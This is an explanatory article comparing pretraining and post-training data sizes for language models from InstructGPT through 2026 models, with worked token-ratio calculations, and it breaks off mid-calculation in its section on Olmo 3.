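# How the size of pretraining corpora compares with the size of post-training datasets, from InstructGPT to the models of 2026

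## What is being compared, and in what units?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a huge, general collection of web pages, code and other writing. They then train it on far smaller datasets that shape its behaviour, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. Together, these smaller datasets make up the post-training dataset. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the American AI company Thinking Machines about efficient ways to adapt models, gives the size of leading models' pretraining in tokens (tens of trillions) but the size of the later datasets in bits (a "gigabit or megabit of training data").

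Most published figures can't be compared directly, because developers usually count pretraining in tokens and post-training in prompts, comparisons or examples. Calculating a ratio requires assuming an average length, in tokens, for the post-training items.

### Pretraining and mid-training

A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. A program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, one item of data is simply a stretch of running text, and the text supplies its own answers: as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers the loss

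$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $x_t$ for the token that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. A page of a thousand tokens therefore gives about a thousand small corrections.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a question. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. A base model might reply with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because quizzes often list such questions one after another.

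Many developers now add a mid-training stage before post-training. It continues next-token prediction on selected or specialised text, so the form of the data and the training signal are the same as in pretraining and only the mixture changes. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found no standard definition of the term, so they defined it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data but with general text still mixed in. One of their mixtures was 20% code and 80% ordinary web text. They report that mid-training typically uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training, and that post-training datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining corpora.

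Mid-training has no sharp boundary with the stages before and after it. Its text often includes instructions paired with answers, which post-training also uses. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an annealing phase inside pretraining, for which researchers typically recommend high-quality data, so selected text used late in pretraining could also be called mid-training data. Anyone who computes a ratio has to decide whether to count those tokens as pretraining or post-training data.

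### Post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Each item in the dataset is a prompt and a response that a person or another model has written. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally mask the prompt, so only the response tokens count toward the loss. The model still processes the prompt, which takes computation, but it does not learn to generate it.

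Masking makes a large difference to the count. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. Without masking, about 95% of the terms in the loss would come from the prompt. The record counts as 1,050 tokens if the prompt is included and 50 if only the response is. For conversations with several turns, some developers compute the loss on only the final reply and others on every reply, so the same file can yield two different totals.

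A preference comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. It comes with three pieces of text (the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one), but the judgment itself is a single choice. In the classic arrangement these comparisons train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual loss as

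$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, while $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Developers usually make one pass over this data to avoid overfitting. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

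In reinforcement learning (RL) the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers, and the model writes everything else. The score may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, for instance whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. Each response or sequence of actions that the model generates is a rollout. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the update for a common family of methods, policy gradients, as

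$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $y$ the rollout and $R(y)$ its reward. There is a sum over tokens here too, much as in SFT. But the reward is one number for the whole rollout and it multiplies every token alike. If a 10,000-token solution ends in the right answer, training makes all of its tokens more probable, including the detours.

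In on-policy distillation, the model generates its own rollouts, as in RL, and a teacher model supplies a target at each token, as in SFT. This gives a much denser signal than a single reward. The Korean company Motif Technologies used this method in the last training stage of the model described in *Motif 3* (2026) to merge the skills of seven specialist teachers into one student.

### Why the published figures do not divide

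Developers count pretraining data in tokens because the number of predictions the model makes in training rises with the number of tokens. Document boundaries hardly matter, since developers pack and split documents to fill rows of fixed length. Developers have traditionally counted post-training data in responses, rankings or problems, because somebody writes each response, ranks each set of alternatives or devises each problem with a checkable answer.

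*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the sizes of its demonstration, ranking and RL datasets in prompts. The number of prompts is a loose measure of the ranking data, because labellers ranked several responses to each prompt, and a ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons.

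Batch sizes for a single model can also be in different units. RLHF Book gives the pretraining batch for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The post-training batch for the same model is 256 prompts of no fixed length.

Converting a prompt count into tokens requires an average length, and the result depends heavily on it. RLHF Book suggests that around one million prompts are enough for SFT to prepare a model very well for the stages that follow. A dataset reported as "1M prompts" would contain 500 million tokens if prompt and response together average 500 tokens, but 10 billion if the responses contain long reasoning and the average is 10,000.

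### Units and the token ratio

The crudest unit is the example, meaning one item of whatever length. Unique tokens are the tokens in a dataset, each counted once however often the model trains on them. Tokens trained on are the unique tokens multiplied by the number of passes; one full pass is an epoch. Response tokens, as above, are the tokens of the answer. The token ratio is then

$$\text{token ratio} = \frac{\text{pretraining tokens}}{\text{post-training tokens}}$$

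and where a developer has published only numbers of items, one can estimate the lower half as

$$\text{post-training tokens trained on} \approx \sum_i n_i \, \ell_i \, e_i$$

with $n_i$ the number of items in dataset $i$, $\ell_i$ their average length in tokens and $e_i$ the number of epochs. For unique tokens, set every $e_i$ to 1. A ratio means little without its counting rule: which stages it covers, where mid-training goes, and whether it includes prompts, repeated passes and rollouts.

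An invented model shows how much the rule matters. Suppose its developer pretrains it for one pass on 1 trillion unique tokens and does no mid-training. Post-training then has three parts:

- SFT on 100,000 examples, each with a 200-token prompt and a 300-token response, for two epochs
- 50,000 preference comparisons, each with a 200-token prompt and two 300-token responses, for one epoch
- RL on 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens, used once, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 5,000 tokens per rollout

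| What counts as post-training | Post-training tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SFT responses only, unique tokens | 30 million | about 33,300:1 |
| SFT prompts and responses, unique tokens | 50 million | 20,000:1 |
| All three datasets without rollouts, unique tokens | 92 million | about 10,900:1 |
| All three datasets without rollouts, tokens trained on | 142 million | about 7,000:1 |
| All three datasets with rollouts, tokens trained on | 942 million | about 1,060:1 |

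All five ratios are correct, and the largest is about 31 times the smallest. Counting the rollouts in the last row causes the largest proportional change, dividing the ratio by about 6.6. The rollouts make up 85% of that row's tokens, though the developer never collected them and they need not be stored in any dataset file. Dividing the trillion pretraining tokens by the 160,000 post-training items gives 6.25 million, which is a number of tokens per item rather than a ratio.

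The comparison changes again when data is measured in bits, because bits measure information and tokens measure length. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from one prediction. That maximum falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to perhaps 3 for most of pretraining, when the model can predict much of the text from context.

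A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most 1 bit for an entire rollout, and it conveys that much only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it conveys about 0.47 bits on average, because failure is the expected outcome. Morris and colleagues put the useful information at $k \cdot H(R)$ bits per prompt, where $k$ is the number of rollouts and $H(R)$ is the entropy, or average surprise, of the reward. A Thinking Machines experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so its rewards conveyed at most about 320,000 bits.

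In the invented model, pretraining at 3 bits a token provides 3 trillion bits, while the 160,000 rollouts provide at most 160,000 bits. Pretraining is 1,250 times larger than the RL stage alone in tokens (counting only rollouts) and almost 19 million times larger in bits.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges, so the second number doesn't measure effect. Some information is also far more useful than the rest. Morris and colleagues applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 7,500 grade-school word problems, three epochs and four rollouts per problem. That makes 90,000 rollouts, so at most 90,000 bits. They trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, and accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. They attribute the difference to the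 reward, which identifies what matters for the task, whereas a model learning from a demonstration has to treat every token as equally worth learning.

Beren (2026) reaches a similar view in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a self-described speculative blog essay. Beren argues that pretraining supplies many bits about the next token but few that bear on whether a given task succeeds, whereas RL supplies few bits, all of which bear on success. Beren accepts the arithmetic, though, and thinks it explains why RL works only on base models that are already strong.

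### A token is not a fixed quantity

The amount of text in a token also varies between developers. Motif Technologies pretrained Motif 3 on about 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with its own tokenizer. According to *Motif 3*, the same training data would exceed 15 trillion tokens in any of the four tokenizers the company compared with its own. The main reason is that Motif's vocabulary includes superword tokens, which span more than one word, so "of the" can be a single token.

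The company measured the difference in bytes of text per token, on samples of 2 million characters for each language or subject. A higher number means fewer tokens for the same text.

| Tokenizer | English | Korean | Chinese | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 5.68 | 5.31 | 3.51 | 4.07 | 4.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.51 | 4.03 | 4.13 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-4 | 4.61 | 3.73 | 3.67 | 3.57 | 3.58 |
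| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.73 | 3.34 | 4.20 | 3.80 | 3.86 |
| GPT-4o | 4.70 | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.92 | 3.75 |

On the English sample, DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer produces 5.68 / 4.73 = 1.20 times as many tokens as Motif's, which turns 12.5 trillion into 15.0 trillion. The factor is 1.59 on Korean and 0.84 on Chinese. The company based its estimate on the English, Korean and mathematics samples and did not retokenize the corpus. Motif's corpus also contains a substantial amount of code, which would lower the figure, since a corpus of only code would come to about 13.4 trillion DeepSeek-V4 tokens. "More than 15 trillion" is a fair rough estimate, but with little margin.

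Token counts for the same text can differ as much between successive models from one company. Anthropic tells customers who move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 that the same input may produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. The increase from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 is about 30%, according to company documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A corpus's token count could therefore grow by a third without any text being added.

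Within a single model, much of this cancels because the same tokenizer counts both sides of the ratio. It cancels fully only if both sides contain the same kinds of text. For example, recounting an English pretraining corpus and an all-code post-training dataset with DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer instead of Motif's would raise the first count by 20% and the second by 7%, and so raise the token ratio by about 12%. That is small beside the 31-fold spread in the invented example. Tokenizers matter more in comparisons of different developers' raw totals.

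### Why people cite the ratio

People cite the ratio mostly because they take it as a sign of how firmly trained behaviour is fixed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a "data view", which treats the difference in data size as evidence that post-training is superficial and mostly brings out what the base model already holds. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims that further fine-tuning tends to push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, and that the size gap is part of the reason. In the paper's theorem, $k$ is the size of the larger dataset divided by that of the smaller, and a small amount of new training data degrades the model's fit to the smaller dataset roughly $k$ times as fast as its fit to the larger one. For the invented model, $k$ could be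 1,060 or 33,300, depending on who did the counting.

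## How large were the two kinds of data from InstructGPT to Llama 3?

Between 2020 and 2024, the pretraining runs behind well-documented models grew from 300 billion tokens to more than 15 trillion, and post-training data grew from tens of thousands of items to tens of millions. OpenAI published average lengths as well as counts for InstructGPT, so calculating its ratios of pretraining to post-training tokens requires few assumptions. Most of the later ratios depend on an average length taken from another dataset.

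### InstructGPT (2022)

OpenAI made InstructGPT by post-training GPT-3. It had pretrained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. It drew those tokens from a collection of about 499 billion, sampling more heavily from the sources it considered better.

| Source | Size (tokens) | Passes in 300 billion tokens of training |
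|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (linked web pages) | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |

GPT-3 trained on about 238 billion unique tokens, assuming OpenAI repeated no text from the two sources it used only in part. The ratios below use 300 billion. Using 238 billion would lower each ratio by about a fifth.

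Post-training used three datasets, shown here without the prompts that OpenAI held back for validation.

| Dataset | Prompts | Average prompt (tokens) | What goes with each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 408 | A demonstration written by a labeller |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 199 | A labeller's ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs |
| RL | 31,144 | 166 | No human label |

Contractors wrote 11,295 of the SFT prompts, and users of OpenAI's commercial service submitted the other 1,430. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for users' prompts. Those averages include the validation data, so the calculation assumes that they also hold for the training data alone:

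$$11{,}295 \times 38 + 1{,}430 \times 88 = 555{,}050 \text{ response tokens}$$

The prompts add 12,725 × 408, or about 5.19 million tokens, for a total of 5.75 million. Dividing 300 billion by this total gives a ratio of about 52,000 to 1, compared with more than 500,000 to 1 without the prompts.

| What counts as post-training | Post-training tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, one pass | 0.56 million | about 540,000:1 |
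| Prompts and demonstrations, one pass | 5.75 million | about 52,000:1 |
| Prompts and demonstrations, 2 epochs | 11.5 million | about 26,000:1 |
| Prompts and demonstrations, 16 epochs | 92 million | about 3,300:1 |

As a baseline for the models that also went through RL, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on the demonstrations alone for 16 epochs. They use the name InstructGPT only for RL models that started from a different SFT run, with only two epochs on the demonstrations. For InstructGPT's SFT stage, 26,000:1 is therefore the better figure for tokens trained on.

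About 90% of the SFT tokens are in the prompts, partly because OpenAI asked contractors to write some prompts as an instruction followed by several worked examples. From each set of $K$ examples, OpenAI made $K$ training items, each with one example as the target and the other $K-1$ in the prompt. A set of five examples therefore appears five times in the dataset, in different arrangements. This means the dataset has fewer than 5.75 million unique tokens, and counting only unique tokens on the post-training side raises the ratio above 52,000:1. The size of the increase depends on how many prompts had this form.

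The ranking data is harder to convert. Each ranking contains 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,207 prompts yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before removing ties. But multiplying the number of pairs by their length would overstate the amount of text. When a prompt has nine outputs, each output belongs to eight pairs, but the reward model processes it only once, because Ouyang and colleagues trained on all the pairs from a prompt together.

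Counting the outputs, of which there were between 133,000 and 299,000, avoids this problem. If they averaged 100 tokens, which is above the demonstrations' average of 44 but far below OpenAI's limit of 1,000 per response, the reward-model dataset holds 20 to 36 million tokens, including prompts. The ratio for this dataset alone is then between 8,200:1 and 15,000:1.

The RL prompts add 5.2 million tokens. Counting each dataset once and leaving out rollouts, all three total between 31 and 47 million tokens. The ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens is then between 9,700:1 and 6,300:1. During RL the model generated 256,000 rollouts, about eight per prompt. At the same assumed 100 tokens each, these would add 26 million tokens and lower the ratio to between 5,300:1 and 4,100:1. None of these totals includes the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the SFT and RL stages.

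### Llama 2 (2023)

Meta's Llama 2 was pretrained on almost seven times as many tokens as GPT-3 but fine-tuned on only about twice as many demonstrations as InstructGPT. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that they used 2 trillion pretraining tokens and 27,540 SFT annotations, each a prompt and an answer. They trained on the annotations for two epochs and computed the loss only on the answers.

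Meta deliberately kept the number small. It had access to millions of third-party examples but found many of them too uniform or too poor in quality, and its results improved notably when it replaced them with fewer, better ones. It stopped collecting annotations once it found that tens of thousands were enough.

In Meta's preference data, prompts averaged 31.4 tokens and responses 234.1. If the 27,540 SFT annotations were about as long, they held about 7.3 million tokens. The ratio of pretraining to SFT tokens would then be about 270,000:1, counting prompts and one pass over the data. That ratio could be several times too high. But even if every annotation had filled the 4,096-token window that Meta used for SFT, the ratio would still have been about 18,000:1.

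Most of the human effort went into preference comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model, chose one and marked the preference on a four-level scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 such comparisons, mostly within longer conversations that averaged 3.9 turns. Meta reports an average of 798.5 tokens per example, but each example contains the conversation so far and only one of the two responses, so there are three reasonable ways to count the tokens.

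| What counts for each comparison | Tokens per comparison | Total | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation and one response | 798.5 | 1.13 billion | about 1,800:1 |
| The conversation and both responses | 1,032.6 | 1.46 billion | about 1,400:1 |
| The conversation twice, once with each response | 1,597.0 | 2.26 billion | about 900:1 |

The 900:1 figure is closest to what a reward model processes. Meta put each response in its own row, preceded by the conversation, so a batch of 512 comparisons had 1,024 rows. It trained each reward model for one pass over its data.

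Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and mixed comparisons from public datasets into both. Meta's own comparisons and the public ones total about 2.9 million and average 595.7 tokens, counting only one response for each. Including all the public comparisons would lower the ratio from 1,800:1 to about 1,150:1, but would overstate how much data Meta used, because it used only a sample of them for at least the helpfulness model.

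The comparisons affect the chat model only through the reward models' scores. Meta trained the reward models to give the two answers more widely separated scores when the annotator strongly preferred one. The chat model then generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the chat model trains on the highest-scoring answer. Touvron and colleagues used only this method, which they call rejection sampling, for the first four versions of the chat model, and then added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. The smaller chat models trained on answers selected from the output of the largest one, which has 70 billion parameters.

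Llama 2's pretraining corpus was perhaps 270,000 times the size of the human-written answers that the chat model learned from directly, and about 900 times the size of the text that the reward models processed. The first ratio leaves out nearly all of the annotators' work, while the second mainly counts text that no annotator wrote and that the chat model did not learn to imitate.

Models generated most of the preference text. For each comparison, the annotator wrote only the latest prompt, and these prompts total about 45 million tokens. The annotator then chose between two responses and rated the strength of the preference on a four-level scale. This judgment has eight possible outcomes, so it carries at most 3 bits. The 1.4 million comparisons therefore contain at most 4.3 million bits of human judgment, excluding the extra labels on the safety data.

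The pretraining figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Meta's later paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives Llama 2's corpus as 1.8 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion. The corpus may have held 1.8 trillion tokens while the model trained on 2 trillion, since Meta repeated the most factual sources more often. Using 1.8 trillion lowers the ratios from 1,800:1 and 900:1 to about 1,600:1 and 800:1.

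### Llama 3 (2024)

Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in April 2024, then added a model with 405 billion in July as part of Llama 3.1. The figures needed to calculate the ratio of pretraining to post-training data are split between the two releases.

For the April models, Meta's model card gives more than 15 trillion pretraining tokens. It describes the fine-tuning data as public instruction datasets plus "over 10M human-annotated examples", without a length. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which covers the July models, gives 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens for the largest model and an average of 1,041.6 tokens per preference example, again with one response. Combining the two sources gives

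$$\frac{15.6 \times 10^{12}}{10 \times 10^{6} \times 1{,}041.6} \approx 1{,}500$$

A ratio of 1,500:1 is therefore an estimate. It assumes that the April examples were as long as the July ones and that all 10 million were comparisons. It also leaves out the public datasets. Other readings of the same numbers give results from about 1,200:1 to 2,500:1:

- If all 10 million were SFT examples, which averaged 846.1 tokens in July, the ratio would be about 1,800:1.
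- If both responses count and the conversation counts once, a comparison has 1,325.6 tokens and the ratio is about 1,200:1. This matches how the July reward model processed the data, since Meta now put the conversation and all its responses in a single row.
- If only new text counts, the ratio is about 2,500:1. Annotators compared responses at every turn of a conversation, and Meta then split the conversation into one example per turn, each with all the earlier turns attached. The same text therefore recurs across examples. A new turn adds a prompt of 44.5 tokens and two responses of 284 tokens, or 612.5 in all.

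The last rule is the fairest for unique tokens. If Meta had divided Llama 2's conversations the same way, the ratio would be about 2,800:1.

The pretraining total is also uncertain. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion more tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. According to the paper, this stage followed the main run of 15.6 trillion tokens, so including it would raise each ratio by about 5%.

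The token totals also understate how much the text grew from Llama 2 to Llama 3. On a sample of English, Llama 2's tokenizer averages 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averages 3.94. At that rate, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens would be about 1.6 trillion in Llama 3's tokenizer. Pretraining data grew about 7.8-fold in tokens and, if the English rate holds for the rest of the corpus, about 9.7-fold in text. The average preference example grew by 30% in tokens and, on the same assumption, by about 62% in text.

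For Llama 3.1, Meta again trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to select among generated answers. But it also replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on comparisons. For DPO, it used mainly the most recent batches, and only comparisons in which the annotator found the chosen response clearly better. Some of the preference text therefore counts as training data for the Llama 3.1 chat model, whereas none did for Llama 2.

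### When synthetic examples overtook human ones

Meta's July 2024 model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists more than 25 million synthetically generated examples in the fine-tuning data and no longer mentions 10 million human-annotated examples. Meta says in a blog post for the same release, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), that it generated the vast majority of its SFT examples synthetically.

At the July average of 846.1 tokens per example, 25 million examples contain about 21 billion tokens, which gives a ratio of about 740:1. Counting only the final response in each conversation lowers the average to 310.4 tokens and raises the ratio to about 2,000:1. Both ratios assume that Meta trained once on each example it generated, but it filtered the data heavily, repeated some high-quality sources several times and used only part of others.

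The coding data allow a rough check of the 740:1 ratio. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that SFT used more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples and that code made up 14.89% of the examples in the SFT mix. If the two figures describe the same data, the mix held about 18 million examples, or 15 billion tokens, for a ratio of about 1,000:1. This suggests that 740:1 is the right order of magnitude.

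Example lengths in the SFT mix vary widely around the average. Long-context examples were only 0.11% of the mix, but at about 38,000 tokens each, they account for roughly 5% of its tokens. Adding modestly more of them would noticeably change the token ratio but barely change the number of examples.

The shift had begun with Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues checked 180 examples by hand and found, to their surprise, that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. They concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing responses than writing them. A year later, human annotations made up 2.4% of Llama 3.1's multilingual SFT data. The rest was 44.2% data adapted from other language tasks, 34.6% translated reasoning problems and 18.8% answers selected by rejection sampling.

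Meta used Llama 3 to generate about a million of its coding dialogues and kept only those that passed every automated check. For each one, the model wrote a programming problem based on a random piece of code, then a solution and a set of tests. Other software checked the code for errors and ran the tests. If something failed, the model received the error and revised its work. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after revision. Meta added these checks because training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked output had not helped and could even make it worse.

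Meta created about another 1.2 million coding dialogues by having the model write explanations or documentation for code from the pretraining data. It also turned mathematical text from the pretraining data into questions and answers. Some material therefore appears in both the pretraining and post-training data, in different forms.

NVIDIA relied even less on human annotation. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company used about 20,000 human-annotated items and generated over 98% of its SFT and preference data synthetically. OpenAI had used more than twice as many human-labelled items for InstructGPT (about 46,000 prompts with demonstrations or rankings), even though Nemotron-4 340B's pretraining was 30 times as long.

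Half of NVIDIA's human-annotated items went into SFT. The other half trained a reward model, which NVIDIA used to pick the better response in most of the synthetic comparisons. About 10,000 annotated items thus helped produce preference datasets of 160,000 and 300,000 examples. NVIDIA generated its first synthetic data with Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and each later round with the latest improved version of its own model. The final model outperformed Mixtral.

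NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron-4 340B on 9 trillion tokens. Its SFT data consisted of 800,000 coding examples, used for one epoch, and 200,000 general examples, used for three. If these examples averaged 846.1 tokens, as Llama 3.1's did, the ratio of pretraining to SFT tokens is about 11,000:1 counting each example once and 7,600:1 counting every epoch. That average may not fit Nemotron's data, but if no example was longer than the 4,096-token sequences used in pretraining, the first ratio is at least about 2,200:1.

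Pretraining data grew faster than SFT data between Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives more than 500,000 SFT examples, used for two epochs. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives more than a million, and an increase in pretraining data from 7 trillion tokens to 18 trillion. If SFT examples average 846.1 tokens, the ratio of unique pretraining tokens to unique SFT tokens rose from about 17,000:1 to 21,000:1.

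Qwen's preference data also came partly from models. In the later part of Qwen2's preference training, the model generated several responses to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a comparison. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 used 150,000 comparisons for DPO. Qwen2.5 then went through an RL stage, which used a separate set of generated responses.

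### One counting rule for all six models

The ratios above are based on different counting rules, so they can't be read as a trend. The table below uses the same rules for every model. SFT data includes prompts and responses. Preference data includes each conversation once and every response to it. Repeated epochs don't add to the count, and neither do rollouts.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | SFT ratio | Preference ratio |
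|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 300 billion | 52,000:1 | 15,000:1 to 8,200:1 (a) |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | 270,000:1 (b) | 1,400:1 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 740:1 (c) | 1,200:1 (d) |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 9 trillion | 11,000:1 (e) | 15,000:1 (e) |
| Qwen2 (2024) | 7 trillion | 17,000:1 (e) | not calculated |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 18 trillion | 21,000:1 (e) | 91,000:1 (e) |

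The estimates assume that (a) ranked outputs average 100 tokens; (b) SFT annotations are as long as a single prompt and response in the preference data; (c) Meta used all 25 million synthetic examples from July; (d) all 10 million human-annotated examples from April were comparisons as long as July's; and (e) items are as long as Llama 3.1's.

From InstructGPT to Llama 2, SFT data shrank relative to pretraining data, while preference data grew. The ratio of pretraining to SFT data rose about fivefold, because pretraining data grew almost sevenfold while SFT data, on the estimate used here, grew by only about a quarter. The ratio of pretraining to preference data fell to between a sixth and an eleventh of its earlier value, because Meta collected 40 to 70 times as much preference text as OpenAI had.

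The differences within 2024 are just as large. The SFT ratio for Qwen2.5 is almost 29 times that for Llama 3.1, although both models were pretrained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens. Part of the gap may come from what was counted, since Meta's 25 million is the number of examples generated and Qwen's million is the number used. The borrowed example length matters less, because Qwen2.5's million examples would have to average about 24,000 tokens each to match Llama 3.1's ratio of 740:1.

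## How has the ratio changed in the models of 2025 and 2026?

The ratio has fallen sharply. Most of the 2024 models above trained on thousands or tens of thousands of pretraining tokens for every SFT token, and Llama 3.1 trained on about 740. The ratio is about 285 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, and about 134 for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. Both newer figures count prompts as well as responses, and include every pass over the data.

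The ratio can be calculated for only a few recent models. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that most developers who release a model's weights disclose their pretraining corpora and training recipes only in part, if at all. The models in this section come mostly from developers who emphasize openness, so these models may not be typical.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra

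NVIDIA pretrained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens. The company's report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), gives the settings of the SFT run, and the number of tokens follows from them. NVIDIA trained on packed sequences, which are rows of fixed length that each hold many conversations. The first stage used 204,800 rows of 294,912 tokens, and the second used 19,200 rows of 515,000 tokens:

$$204{,}800 \times 294{,}912 + 19{,}200 \times 515{,}000 \approx 70.3 \text{ billion tokens}$$

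Dividing 20 trillion by 70.3 billion gives about 285:1.

This calculation assumes that the "samples" in NVIDIA's settings are rows, which is the only sensible reading. If they were single conversations, NVIDIA would have trained on only 224,000 of them, but the report lists about 9 million SFT examples, including 3.7 million in mathematics and 3.5 million in competitive programming.

The 70.3 billion is an upper limit on the text in those rows. NVIDIA didn't split or shorten conversations to fill the rows, so some have empty space at the end. The gaps should be small, though, because the packing program puts each conversation into the row where it leaves the least space.

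The 70.3 billion figure is a much looser upper limit on response tokens. For Ultra's predecessor, NVIDIA computed the SFT loss only on output tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). In Ultra's multi-turn chat data, only the final reply counted toward the loss, because NVIDIA had deliberately put weaker replies in some of the earlier turns. Records of tool use also contain text the tools returned, such as web pages or error messages. If half of the 70.3 billion tokens were responses, the ratio of pretraining tokens to response tokens would be about 570:1.

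The total also leaves out part of Ultra's post-training. Ultra went through RL, and NVIDIA then used on-policy distillation to transfer skills to it from more than ten specialised teacher models that NVIDIA had trained, some with their own SFT data. The 285:1 ratio therefore describes only Ultra's general SFT run.

NVIDIA shortened Ultra's pretraining run to 20 trillion tokens after training became unstable at around 8 trillion and again at around 16 trillion. It traced the first failure to a change in numerical precision but never found the cause of the second. Nemotron 3 Super had trained on 25 trillion tokens, and with that much pretraining and the same SFT data, Ultra's ratio would have been about 356:1.

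### Olmo 3

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document both the pretraining and post-training data more fully in *Olmo 3*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on 5.93 trillion tokens of general text, 100 billion of mid-training data and 50 billion from a mixture rich in long documents, for a total of 6.08 trillion. One of the models they made from it, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT dataset has 2,268,468 examples and 45.4 billion "total tokens", which gives a ratio of about 134:1.

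The ratio depends heavily on what that total covers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model trained on an expanded version of the same data, uses the 45.4 billion to calculate its own total and notes that it includes masked tokens such as prompts. Neither report says whether the total covers one or both of the model's passes over the data.

The speed of training suggests that it covers both. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, each SFT run took 36 hours on 256 GPUs. In pretraining, each GPU had processed 1,960 tokens per second. At the same speed, an SFT run would get through

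$$256 \times 36 \times 3{,}600 \times 1{,}960 \approx 65 \text{ billion tokens}$$

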